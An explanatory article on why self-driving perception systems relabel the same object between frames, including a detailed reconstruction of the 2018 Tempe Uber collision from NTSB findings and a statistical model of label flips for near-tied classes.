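# Why perception systems relabel the same object within seconds, and how reliable they are for pedestrians

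## How a perception system arrives at an object's label

An automated vehicle's perception system turns sensor readings into a list of the objects around the car, giving each object's position, speed and a class label such as car, bicycle or pedestrian. The system recomputes this list many times a second. Each label is an estimate, so it can change even when the object doesn't. One person may be labeled a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle within a few seconds, as happened before the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

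### From the sensors to the brakes

Cameras, lidar and radar supply the raw data. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it doesn't need daylight. Radar does much the same with radio waves. A frame is one image or one full laser scan. A program called a detector searches each frame and outputs a detection for every object it finds. Each detection includes a box that marks the object's position and size, and a number, called a class score, for each possible class.

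Autoware, an open-source software package for automated driving, can run several detectors at once. Its public *Perception component reference implementation design*, which covers version 2.0.0, describes a default lidar detector, CenterPoint, that searches a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car in each direction. CenterPoint divides this area into cells 0.32 metres wide, so a standing adult, seen from above, spans only one or two cells each way. An optional second model for short range halves the cell size, mainly to help detect pedestrians and cyclists. Other setups add a camera detector, or a radar detector for distant objects. A cruder method, clustering, groups neighbouring laser points without first classifying the object.

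Most of these detectors are neural networks, and for years the standard kind was the convolutional network. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers. A filter is a much smaller grid, often three by three, of numbers learned in training. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each filter number by the image number beneath it, and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. It then slides the filter one step along and repeats. The new grid, usually called a map, has high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so that edges can combine into outlines, and outlines into legs or wheels. Between some layers the network subsamples a map, keeping only every second position. This saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the scene, but it also makes the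 scores sensitive to tiny shifts of the image. The last layers convert the maps into boxes and class scores.

Many current detectors instead use a transformer, a network that can use information from every other patch of the image when it processes each patch. This makes little difference to the later stages. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) ran two convolutional detectors and one transformer on the same dashcam video, and all three produced boxes with a class and a confidence score. The number of frames a detector uses matters more. A single-image detector scores each frame without using its earlier results. Others, such as StreamPETR and BEVFormer, both available as Autoware packages, carry information over from earlier frames.

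In the object-detection experiments in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016), the detector gave each candidate region one score per class. A threshold then removed the weak candidates, and a further step removed overlapping duplicates. The highest-scoring class that remains for an object normally becomes its label.

Suppose a person walks across the road ahead, and a detector with a threshold of 0.35 records three frames a tenth of a second apart. The scores are invented, and they don't have to add up to one because many detectors compute each class score separately.

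| Frame | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Car | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.06 | pedestrian |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.05 | bicycle |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.04 | nothing |

Between frames 1 and 2, two scores change by 0.05 each. This is enough to change the label because the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the next, is only 0.07. In frame 3, the pedestrian score is the highest again, but it is below the threshold, so the person disappears from the output.

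The threshold therefore affects which kind of error appears in the record. Autoware's CenterPoint uses 0.35, its camera detector BEVDet uses 0.2, and Taherin and colleagues used 0.5. Scores from different models are not on the same scale, so these thresholds do not show which detector is strictest. With the invented scores, a threshold of 0.2 yields a pedestrian in the third frame, and the record shows two label changes. At 0.5 it shows none, because all three frames come out empty and the pedestrian is missed.

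The tracker then links detections from successive frames into a track, which the system treats as one physical object. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which Taherin and colleagues describe as alternating between two steps. The predict step moves each object forward along its estimated course, which increases uncertainty about its position. The update step uses a new detection to reduce that uncertainty. In the example, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second has moved 15 centimetres by frame 2, so the new box lies close to the predicted position and the tracker links the "bicycle" detection to the "pedestrian" detection in one track. Frame 3 has no detection, so the track continues on prediction alone. The track's label at that point depends on how the tracker smooths labels, which differs between designs.

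Whether a detection may join a track depends on its class label as well as its position. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* applies distance and size limits that vary by class, and a table rules out some pairs of classes altogether. In the default table, one class matches only itself, four classes match one another, and so do another three. The documentation does not give the order of the classes, but the size limits for the group of three are very small, which suggests that it consists of pedestrian, bicycle and motorcycle. The group of four would then be car, truck, bus and trailer, and the remaining class would be "unknown". If that reading is right, an object whose label switches between pedestrian and bicycle can stay on one track. If the label switches between car and pedestrian, the new detection has to start a new track without the old track's tracking history (its stored earlier positions).

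Autoware's developers evidently treat some label changes as routine. Their tracker runs pedestrian and bicycle motion models side by side so that a track can switch between them. It does the same for passenger cars and large vehicles, which the documentation describes as hard to tell apart.

A prediction module then extends each track into the future, and a planner compares the predicted paths with the car's intended route. If they would meet, the planner slows or stops the car. Autoware's tracker publishes its list ten times a second by default. A car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 1.7 metres between lists, so a single bad frame matters little, but the car travels nearly 17 metres during a second of confusion.

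### What counts as relabelling

Relabelling occurs when a perception system gives the same physical object different class labels at two moments, although the object's true class has not changed. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) shows a clear example from video, in which a detector labelled a fox correctly in one frame and as a sheep in a nearby one.

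A person with a bicycle can change class, so not every change of label is relabelling. Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street scenes, defines a "person" as anyone who would mainly use their own legs to move, including someone who pushes a bicycle or stands next to one with both legs on the same side of it. Someone riding the bicycle is a "rider". If a person swings a leg over the saddle and the label changes from person to rider, the object has changed class and the system has updated the label correctly. If the same person pushes the bicycle across the road and the label changes from pedestrian to bicycle and back, the system has relabelled the object twice.

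Whether a label is correct depends on what the box represents. Cityscapes annotates the person and the bicycle as separate objects, so a "bicycle" label on the bicycle remains correct throughout. Autoware's documentation for a learned prediction model pairs the label "bicycle" with the category "cyclist", which suggests that the rider and bicycle form one object. A single box around a person and the bicycle they are pushing fits neither scheme well, so anyone counting label changes has to decide beforehand how to treat such cases.

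A missed detection is a different failure from a changed label, because the system outputs nothing for the object. Taherin and colleagues use "detector flicker" for brief missed detections, in which a visible object falls below the confidence threshold because of partial occlusion, motion blur, or a change in light or scale. They kept recently confident objects in the output at their predicted positions for at most two frames. On 200 dashcam clips, this raised average precision, a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from between 0.572 and 0.578 to 0.617, the largest gain from any part of their method. In trial runs, windows of five or eight frames lowered accuracy because outdated boxes lingered. The gain suggests that short gaps are common enough to be worth repairing, but it doesn't show how often labels change.

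A drop in accuracy between neighbouring frames may have little to do with the label. For each video frame, Shankar and colleagues took up to ten frames on either side that human reviewers had judged visually similar, and scored detectors on the worst of them. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 62.8 to 48.8 points of mean average precision, a loss of 14.0. When they ignored the class, so that only the box had to be right, it still lost 12.4. The two losses start from different baselines, so subtracting them would not show how much of the loss came from labels. But the boxes were clearly unstable themselves, which makes total error figures a poor guide to relabelling. The detectors date from 2019 or earlier, so these figures should not be taken to describe current ones.

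Identity switches are harder to distinguish from relabelling because the two can look the same in the tracker's log. *Discriminative and Efficient Label Propagation on Complementary Graphs for Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) defines a switching error as the moment when a tracker starts to follow another object. If a cyclist passes in front of a pedestrian and the pedestrian's track continues on the cyclist, the track's label changes from pedestrian to bicycle, even though the detector was right both times. *Multi-Object Tracking with Multiple Cues and Switcher-Aware Classification* (2019) reports that most identity switches occur when two targets meet with a large overlap, as in this example.

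Terms vary between papers. The review *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) illustrates an ID switch with an object that leaves the frame and returns under a new number. The 2015 paper uses a separate term, re-initialization, for a lost object that returns on a new track. In practice, developers have to deal with gaps and changed numbers together. For example, a modification to Autoware by the developer Koldaev stores the history of people near crosswalks who briefly vanish from detection or reappear under a different ID.

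A wrong class can also cause an identity switch. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) describes a red bus for which an existing tracker produced both errors, and traces both to the detector's misjudgment of the class. A table of forbidden class pairs like Autoware's would produce this effect. When it does, a study that examines one track at a time will miss the relabelling, because each of the two tracks has a constant label. Finding it requires matching both tracks to the same bus.

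Label stability and accuracy need to be measured separately. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a bicycle in every frame, it has zero label changes and therefore a perfect stability score, even though every label is wrong.

A change from "unknown" to "pedestrian" is a justified refinement, because "unknown" did not assign the object to a wrong class. A person far from the car may return only a few laser points, enough to show that something is there. In Autoware's combined camera and lidar setup, a cluster of laser points takes the class of the camera detection it falls within, so an unclassified cluster can gain a class as the person comes nearer and the camera detector finds them. This exception should cover only the first move from "unknown" to the right class. A change from "pedestrian" back to "unknown" counts as relabelling, because information has been lost. So does a change from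 "car" to "pedestrian" on a person, even though the second label is correct.

### Why path prediction depends on the class

The planner needs a forecast of where each object will be in a few seconds, and that forecast depends largely on the label. An older version of Autoware's prediction module, *map_based_prediction*, predicts that passenger cars, buses and trucks will follow the course of the road. For a person, it extends a straight line at constant velocity, except around crosswalks. If pedestrians or cyclists move toward a crosswalk or stop near one, the module assumes they intend to cross and adds a path to the other side. For someone standing still in the roadway, it adds two paths, one to each side, because the person's motion doesn't show which way they will go. The *Prediction Module* of WATonomous, another open-source driving project, also begins by retrieving the object's type.

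Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*, tried to find out how useful such distinctions are. They used recordings from the old centre of Delft, where cars, cyclists and pedestrians share narrow streets. They started with a prediction network that used one map of lanes for all road users, and built three versions of it. Vehicles could move along lanes only in the legal direction and cyclists could move in both directions, while pedestrians had a star of possible directions centred on themselves and aligned with the nearest lane.

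Prediction error fell by up to 22.2% for pedestrians, 20.0% for cyclists and 18.2% for vehicles with the class-specific versions and extra training on automatically labelled tracks. Error was measured as the average distance between the true path and the best of ten predicted paths. Some of the gain came from the extra training data, so these percentages overstate the effect of using the class alone. This design also makes a wrong label more harmful, because it selects the wrong map and the wrong network.

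The label can also determine whether an object gets a predicted path or a response. Autoware's learned prediction model publishes predictions only for the classes the user lists. If the list included vehicles and pedestrians but not cyclists, the model would stop publishing predictions for a pedestrian whose label changed to "bicycle". The crosswalk module of Autoware's planner has a separate on/off setting for each of four classes: unknown, pedestrian, bicycle and motorcycle. The module yields to an object whose predicted path enters a zone around the crosswalk, so the label affects yielding through both the setting and the predicted path.

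A wrong label does not always produce a wrong forecast, because measured motion can override it. For example, a detector might label a person crossing the road away from any crosswalk as a car. Autoware's older module normally predicts that a car will follow its lane, but if an object on a lane moves in a different direction from the road, the module falls back on a straight-line forecast, the same one it would have given the person as a pedestrian. This fallback requires an estimate of the object's direction. If the label change has started a new track, the tracker has only one position and needs at least one more frame to estimate direction, unless the detector supplies a velocity.

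## The Tempe collision of 2018, label by label

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds. It changed her label more than five times, never to "pedestrian", and discarded her tracking history with each change.

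The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from ATG and examined a playback of the sensor output. It published the sequence of labels in its *Vehicle Automation Report* and again in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The recorded labels

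The car was travelling north at about 45 mph (72 kilometres an hour) in the right of two through lanes. Herzberg came from the median on its left. When the radar first detected her, she was about three metres from the median kerb, where two left-turn lanes begin to form. She then crossed the left through lane and entered the car's lane. If the impact took place near the middle of the right lane, the lane widths in the report imply that she was moving at about 1.7 metres a second.

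| Seconds before impact | Car's distance from impact point | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 102 m | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | 82 m | vehicle (lidar) | static |
| 3.9 | 76 m | vehicle (lidar) | along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | alternates between static and the left through lane |
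| 2.6 | 50 m | bicycle (lidar) | static |
| 2.5 | 48 m | bicycle (lidar) | along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | other (lidar) | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle (lidar) | along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The system used the label "other" for unknown objects. The labels, times and paths come from the NTSB. The distances are estimates from the recorded speeds, and are within about three metres of the two distances the NTSB gives.

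Unlike the later changes, the one at 5.2 seconds was a handover between two sensors. The radar had labelled Herzberg a vehicle, and the lidar then detected her for the first time and treated her as a new object. From 4.2 seconds onward, all the changes were in labels recorded as the lidar's. The NTSB says only that the label alternated "several times" between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, so nobody can calculate a flip rate (the share of consecutive pairs of observations in which the label changes) from the published table.

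Early press accounts give the labels in a different order. Fortune (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings that May, said the sensors identified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and that the system recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. The final figure is 1.2 seconds, and the final table starts with the radar's "vehicle" label. One sentence of the NTSB's technical report still follows the old order, saying she was initially classified as "other". This contradicts the table two pages earlier, although the old order is correct if only the lidar's labels are counted.

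### Why the changes mattered

ATG's system based its forecasts on an object's tracking history and a goal, meaning the movement that the system treated as typical of that class of object in that place. For a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane with the traffic.

When the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. This caused only a short direct delay. The system took 0.3 seconds to forecast movement again after the change to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, and 0.1 seconds after the change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. Losing the earlier positions was more serious, because Herzberg had walked about five metres across the road between the first detection and the change to "bicycle", and the new forecast ignored that movement.

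The system assigned no goal to an object labeled "other". It treated the object as stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. So as the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other", the forecast alternated between a vehicle driving along the next lane and a stationary object in that lane. Neither forecast put the object in the car's path, so neither called for braking.

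The system assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could still forecast a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it continually detected them and classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it never applied these rules to her.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg had begun to enter the car's lane, and the label changed back to "other". The system treated her as a motionless object partly in its way and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. That plan remained valid for two more data points. At 1.2 seconds the label became "bicycle", with a predicted path along the car's lane. The system could no longer steer clear and classed the situation as an emergency.

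ATG defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed its braking for one second, a step known as action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. ATG had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the hazard was still there after a second, the system braked up to its limits, provided that this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

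The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the system alerted the operator when suppression began, but according to the NTSB's final report she got no alert at that point. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had lost some speed by then only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

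### When braking had to begin

The system's own limits determine the latest moment at which it could have stopped without declaring an emergency. At 44.6 mph the car covered 19.9 metres a second. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². During that time the car travels

19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 25.6 metres

and loses 4.9 metres a second of speed. From the remaining 15.0 metres a second, it needs a further

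15.0² / (2 × 7) = 16.1 metres

to stop, which makes about 42 metres in all. According to the recorded speeds, the car was 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before it got there.

This calculation assumes a level road, brakes that respond at once, and a planner that uses its full limits from the start. A delay in the planner or the brakes would move the deadline earlier. The calculation also assumes that deceleration ends abruptly at standstill. If the jerk limit applied there too, the car would need about half a metre more to stop.

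Slowing down without stopping might have been enough, since Herzberg was walking out of the car's way. But that hardly changes the deadline for braking. To reach the impact point one second later within the same limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the actual impact.

The last chance for an ordinary stop passed 2.2 seconds before impact. The system had wrongly labeled Herzberg a "bicycle" for 0.4 seconds by then, and it kept that label for another 0.7. For the first tenth of a second under that label, it predicted that she would stay where she was, and after that it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Once the last chance for an ordinary stop had passed, any plan for a full stop would have exceeded the limits and triggered the one-second suppression. By the end of that second, a full stop would have exceeded the limits by even more.

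The system's braking limits accounted for nearly half of the 42 metres the car needed to stop. At a constant 7 m/s², without the gradual build-up, it would have needed about 28 metres. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road, which would have stopped it from the same speed in about 22 metres. When the system detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, about 22 metres from the impact point. Stopping from that speed at 0.92 g takes about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so even with full braking the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian, but at a far lower speed than 39 mph.

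Removing only the one-second suppression of braking would have achieved much less. If the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept to its jerk limit, the car would have struck Herzberg at about 35 mph. The jerk limit did more than the suppression to keep the impact speed high, although press coverage focused on the suppression.

### Whether a steady label would have saved her

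If the label had stayed "vehicle" from the lidar's first detection onward, the system would have kept the pedestrian's tracking history, but also the goal of driving along the lane. The log shows that 3.9 seconds before impact, when she had been labeled a "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, the system predicted that she would continue along the left through lane. A longer history would have shown her moving steadily sideways, and the system might then have predicted a lane change into the car's path. Neither NTSB document explains how the system weighed history against goal, so we can't tell whether it would have done so.

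There is a better test of whether a steady "bicycle" label would have helped, because the system held that label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. In that time Herzberg walked nearly two metres, almost half the width of the lane, and the system was using her history again. The table lists every change of forecast and shows none between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds, so more than a second of consistent labelling didn't produce a forecast that she would cross. A "bicycle" label held since 5.2 seconds would have provided three seconds of history and about five metres of sideways movement by the braking deadline, which may or may not have been enough to outweigh the goal. If it wasn't, the conflict would have appeared only as she entered the car's lane, at about 1.5 seconds, too late to stop within the limits.

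"Pedestrian" is the most promising case. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it would not have assumed she was following a lane, and a forecast based on her velocity would have taken her straight across the car's path. If the system had given her this label from 5.2 seconds before impact and needed the same 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to establish her motion, it would have had a correct forecast more than 2.5 seconds before the deadline. Even a change to "pedestrian" at 2.6 seconds, when the system actually chose "bicycle", could just have been in time. The outcome is still uncertain, because the NTSB wrote only that the system "might" predict a midblock crossing for such a person, and the planner would have had to respond promptly.

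The correct label would probably have saved her, but a wrong label might well not have, even if it had stayed the same. The label changes contributed to her death by repeatedly erasing the evidence that she was walking across the road, but they don't fully explain it.

### The cameras and the dark

A common account of the crash, that a camera-based network failed to recognise a pedestrian at night, began with the dashcam video. In the footage, Herzberg seems to appear suddenly, dressed in black on a dark street. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* reported that week that Tempe's police chief had cautiously speculated from the video that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided the collision.

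NTSB investigators who visited the street at the same hour in the following days found visibility considerably greater than in the recording. The recording also shows that Herzberg wore white shoes and blue jeans under a dark coat. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car toward a colleague who wore similar clothes and held a bicycle, and could see the colleague from 637 feet (194 metres). The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might have needed to be closer. Still, 637 feet is nearly twice the distance at which the radar first detected Herzberg.

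The labels don't fit the camera account either. The first is recorded as coming from the radar and all the others from the lidar, which supplies its own light. The lidar picked up Herzberg at about 100 metres, roughly its stated range. Marta Thoma Hall, president of Velodyne, which made the lidar, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that it could clearly image Herzberg and her bicycle but didn't decide when to brake. The company also insisted that its equipment worked in the dark, according to the BBC's *Sensor firm Velodyne 'baffled' by Uber self-driving death*. Velodyne had an obvious interest in saying so, but the log supports its claims about detection.

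The cameras may still have contributed to the error. The system combined lidar, radar and cameras to classify objects, with a priority scheme that favoured some sensors over others, and the forward camera was partly intended to detect pedestrians. Its recording shows Herzberg only from about two seconds before impact, slightly after the braking deadline. In daylight, the camera might have supplied a "pedestrian" label early enough to override the lidar's incorrect one, but neither NTSB document says whether the cameras contributed to her label.

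Neither the NTSB's final report nor the technical report identifies the type of model that produced the labels, gives class scores, or explains why the labels alternated. The final report mentions machine learning once in its analysis, in a general remark about how developers build such systems. A person pushing a bicycle has features of two classes, which makes a near-tie plausible, and sparse laser returns at long range could also have contributed. Both explanations are guesses for this crash.

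### The missing crosswalk

According to the NTSB's technical report, the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and failed to predict her goal because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. This explanation has caused lasting confusion. IEEE Spectrum turned it into a flat statement that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

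Both NTSB documents describe how the system handled pedestrians away from crosswalks. It gave them no goal and could forecast their path from their velocity. This rule would have been pointless if the system could not label anyone there a pedestrian. In that case, the label would have depended on the map, and better recognition of people wouldn't have helped.

The factual part of the final report repeats the sentence almost word for word, but the analysis is more careful. There the NTSB writes that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It gives three reasons for the wrong forecast: the system failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, it dropped tracking history when a label changed, and it had no jaywalking goal. On this reading, the missing crosswalk helps explain why the system predicted her path wrongly, but not why it mislabeled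 her. This reading is more likely because it is the only one that fits the rest of the design. The older sentence is still in the version that the NTSB reissued in June 2020 to correct the title page.

### Probable cause and later changes

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the collision to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her, and didn't mention labels. She was streaming a television show, and she looked down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

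The NTSB listed ATG's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. The NTSB addressed the labelling failure in a separate finding, that ATG did not adequately manage the known risk of its system's limitations. It expected a system under development to misclassify some objects, but criticised ATG for having too few safeguards for when this happened. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators were used to people crossing in the middle of the block.

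The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. ATG's system switched AEB off whenever it took control, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with AEB on, and the car started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

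When ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's AEB switched on and put two operators in each car. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. ATG also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the deceleration limit stayed at 7 m/s², the higher jerk limit alone would reduce the stopping distance at 44.6 mph from 42 metres to about 32, and move the deadline for braking in the Tempe case from 2.2 to about 1.7 seconds before impact.

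ATG reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the change would have worked at 45 mph.

The company also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It said the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the collision. That is well over the 2.2 seconds the old limits required, so the result is plausible if the label was right.

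ATG ran this test itself, on a single scene, with software finished six months after the crash. The NTSB reported the results without describing an independent check, and it doesn't say whether engineers had used the Tempe recording while developing the new version. The software also contained changes beyond those on the published list, so the simulation can't show which changes produced the result. Keeping the tracking history and adding a jaywalking goal would improve the forecast, but neither alone would explain why the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when the old version never had.

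## Nearly tied classes and how label changes are counted

The Tempe log contains labels but no class scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the top two classes were at each step. A short calculation shows how much the number of label changes depends on that margin.

### From class scores to label changes

Many classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into probabilities. If a detector gives an object the raw score *a* as a pedestrian and *b* as a bicycle, and there are no other classes, then

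P(pedestrian) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

The percentages depend only on the gap *a* − *b*. A gap of 0.2 gives 55% for pedestrian and 45% for bicycle. If a slight change in the image lowers *a* by 0.15 and raises *b* by 0.15, the gap becomes −0.1 and bicycle leads with 52.5%. With a gap of 4, the same change only lowers pedestrian from 98.2% to 97.6%. Detectors that score each class separately can also switch labels when two classes are nearly tied.

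A simple model shows how often such reversals should happen. Suppose the gap fluctuates from frame to frame around some average, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and its values in consecutive frames have a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 1 each frame repeats the last one exactly, and at ρ = 0 consecutive frames are unrelated. If the average gap is zero, so that the classes are tied in the long run, the chance that the label changes from one frame to the next is

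arccos(ρ) / π

The reason is geometric. Two values with correlation ρ behave like the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two axes that meet at an angle of arccos(ρ). The projections have opposite signs when the arrow points into either of two wedges, each arccos(ρ) wide, which together cover a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the circle.

At ρ = 0.9, the chance that the label changes from one frame to the next is 14.4%, or about 1.4 changes a second at 10 frames a second. Even at ρ = 0.99, a tied object's label changes about every 2.2 seconds.

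An average lead for the right class reduces this quickly. When ρ is close to one, a lead of *m* standard deviations multiplies the chance by roughly exp(−*m*²/2). The full calculation for ρ = 0.9 gives these values:

| Average lead of the right class | Chance of a change per frame | Average time between changes at 10 frames a second | Frames with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 14.4% | 0.7 s | 50% |
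| 1 | 8.6% | 1.2 s | 16% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 5.3 s | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 68 s | 0.1% |

When the correct class leads by two standard deviations, a wrong label lasts on average about 2.4 frames, or a quarter of a second. The label changes twice, to the wrong class and back, so a system that discards tracking history at each change, as the Tempe car's did, loses it twice.

The model is too simple in several ways. It assumes that ρ is 0.9 and that the average gap stays constant, but on a real road the gap tends to grow as the car gets closer to the object and can drop suddenly when something blocks the view. Slow influences, such as an awkward viewing angle that lasts a second or more, produce longer runs of wrong labels than a single correlation can describe. Real detectors also have more than two classes and a threshold below which they stop reporting the object. The model is useful mainly because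 it shows that ordinary noise can explain frequent label changes when the average gap is small, and that the same noise rarely changes the label when the gap is large.

### Why some margins are small

A distant person covers few pixels and reflects few laser beams. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the output of CenterPoint, the type of lidar detector Autoware uses by default, varied for the same object over half a second. The output became less steady with distance and steadier with the number of laser points on the object, up to about 125 points. For another detector, which merged 16 laser scans, the steadiness of the confidence score was 98.4 out of 100 within 30 metres and 90.2 beyond 50 metres. These figures describe how much one confidence score fluctuates, so they are only indirect evidence about the margin between two scores. Fluctuation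 still matters, because noisier scores make a label change more likely at a given margin.

*nuScenes* (2020), which describes a widely used collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore, reports that pedestrians and bicycles return fewer laser points than cars because their surfaces are smaller and less reflective. In its tests, a lidar network reached an average precision of 59.7% for pedestrians but 1.1% for bicycles, while a camera network reached 37.0% and 24.5%. When the lidar test included only objects on roads and sidewalks, the bicycle figure rose to 30%, probably because many of the excluded bicycles were parked and partly hidden. These figures measure detection rather than labelling and come from old networks. Still, a car with both sensors may get strong evidence for "pedestrian" from one and for "bicycle" from the other.

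Partial occlusion can hide the features that distinguish two classes. A parked car that hides a cyclist from the waist down also hides the pedals and wheels, so the visible part looks much like a person on foot. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how the same effect can make the label of a partly hidden traffic sign alternate between two similar classes over several seconds.

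A network trained on few examples of a type of object also has little basis for giving it a high score. The *data card nuScenes* counts 208,240 boxes around adults but only 503 around wheelchairs and 395 in a category called personal mobility. The number of different wheelchair users must be smaller than 503, because one person gets a new box in every annotated frame. *X World* (2021) points out that rare conditions are even rarer in combination. Few recordings show a wheelchair user, and far fewer show one crossing an intersection at night.

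It is harder to show that rarity alone makes labels unstable. Wang and colleagues found that detections of long vehicles, such as buses and trucks, were less stable than detections of cars. They suggest this is partly because the data contain fewer long vehicles, but also because the network has to process a larger area to cover a whole bus.

### What the major datasets call the same person

A margin can also be small because no class fits the object. A detector learns its classes from human annotators, who follow their dataset's rules, and datasets have different rules for labeling people who aren't simply walking.

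Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists only two human classes, "person" and "rider". A rider is anyone who would use a device to move, including a bicycle, wheelchair, skateboard or horse, so a wheelchair user is in the same class as a motorcyclist. The label for a person standing at a bicycle depends on which side of it their legs are on, which at long range is a difference of a few pixels.

The nuScenes annotators used 23 categories. For the detection task, the organisers merged similar categories and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility became "void", so they have no class in the task. Rarity alone can't explain this choice. Children (2,066 annotations) and police officers (727) were also far below the limit, but the organisers kept them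 by merging them into "pedestrian", and could have done the same with wheelchair users.

A newer dataset, *Mixed Signals* (2025), defines pedestrians as people "traveling on foot". This covers someone pushing a bicycle but not someone in a wheelchair. The definition of its class for portable personal mobility vehicles lists electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways, but not wheelchairs. Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses four classes for the boxes in its public dataset: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign. For a subset of 100,000 camera images, it also labels individual pixels with 28 classes, including separate ones for bicycles and cyclists.

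| Dataset | Person pushing a bicycle | Person riding a bicycle | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | person, plus a separate bicycle | rider, plus a separate bicycle | rider |
| nuScenes, detection task | class list leaves it open | no rider class | no class ("void") |
| Mixed Signals | pedestrian | bicycle class, with no mention of the rider | fits neither the pedestrian nor the mobility definition |
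| Waymo, boxes | class list leaves it open | cyclist | class list leaves it open |

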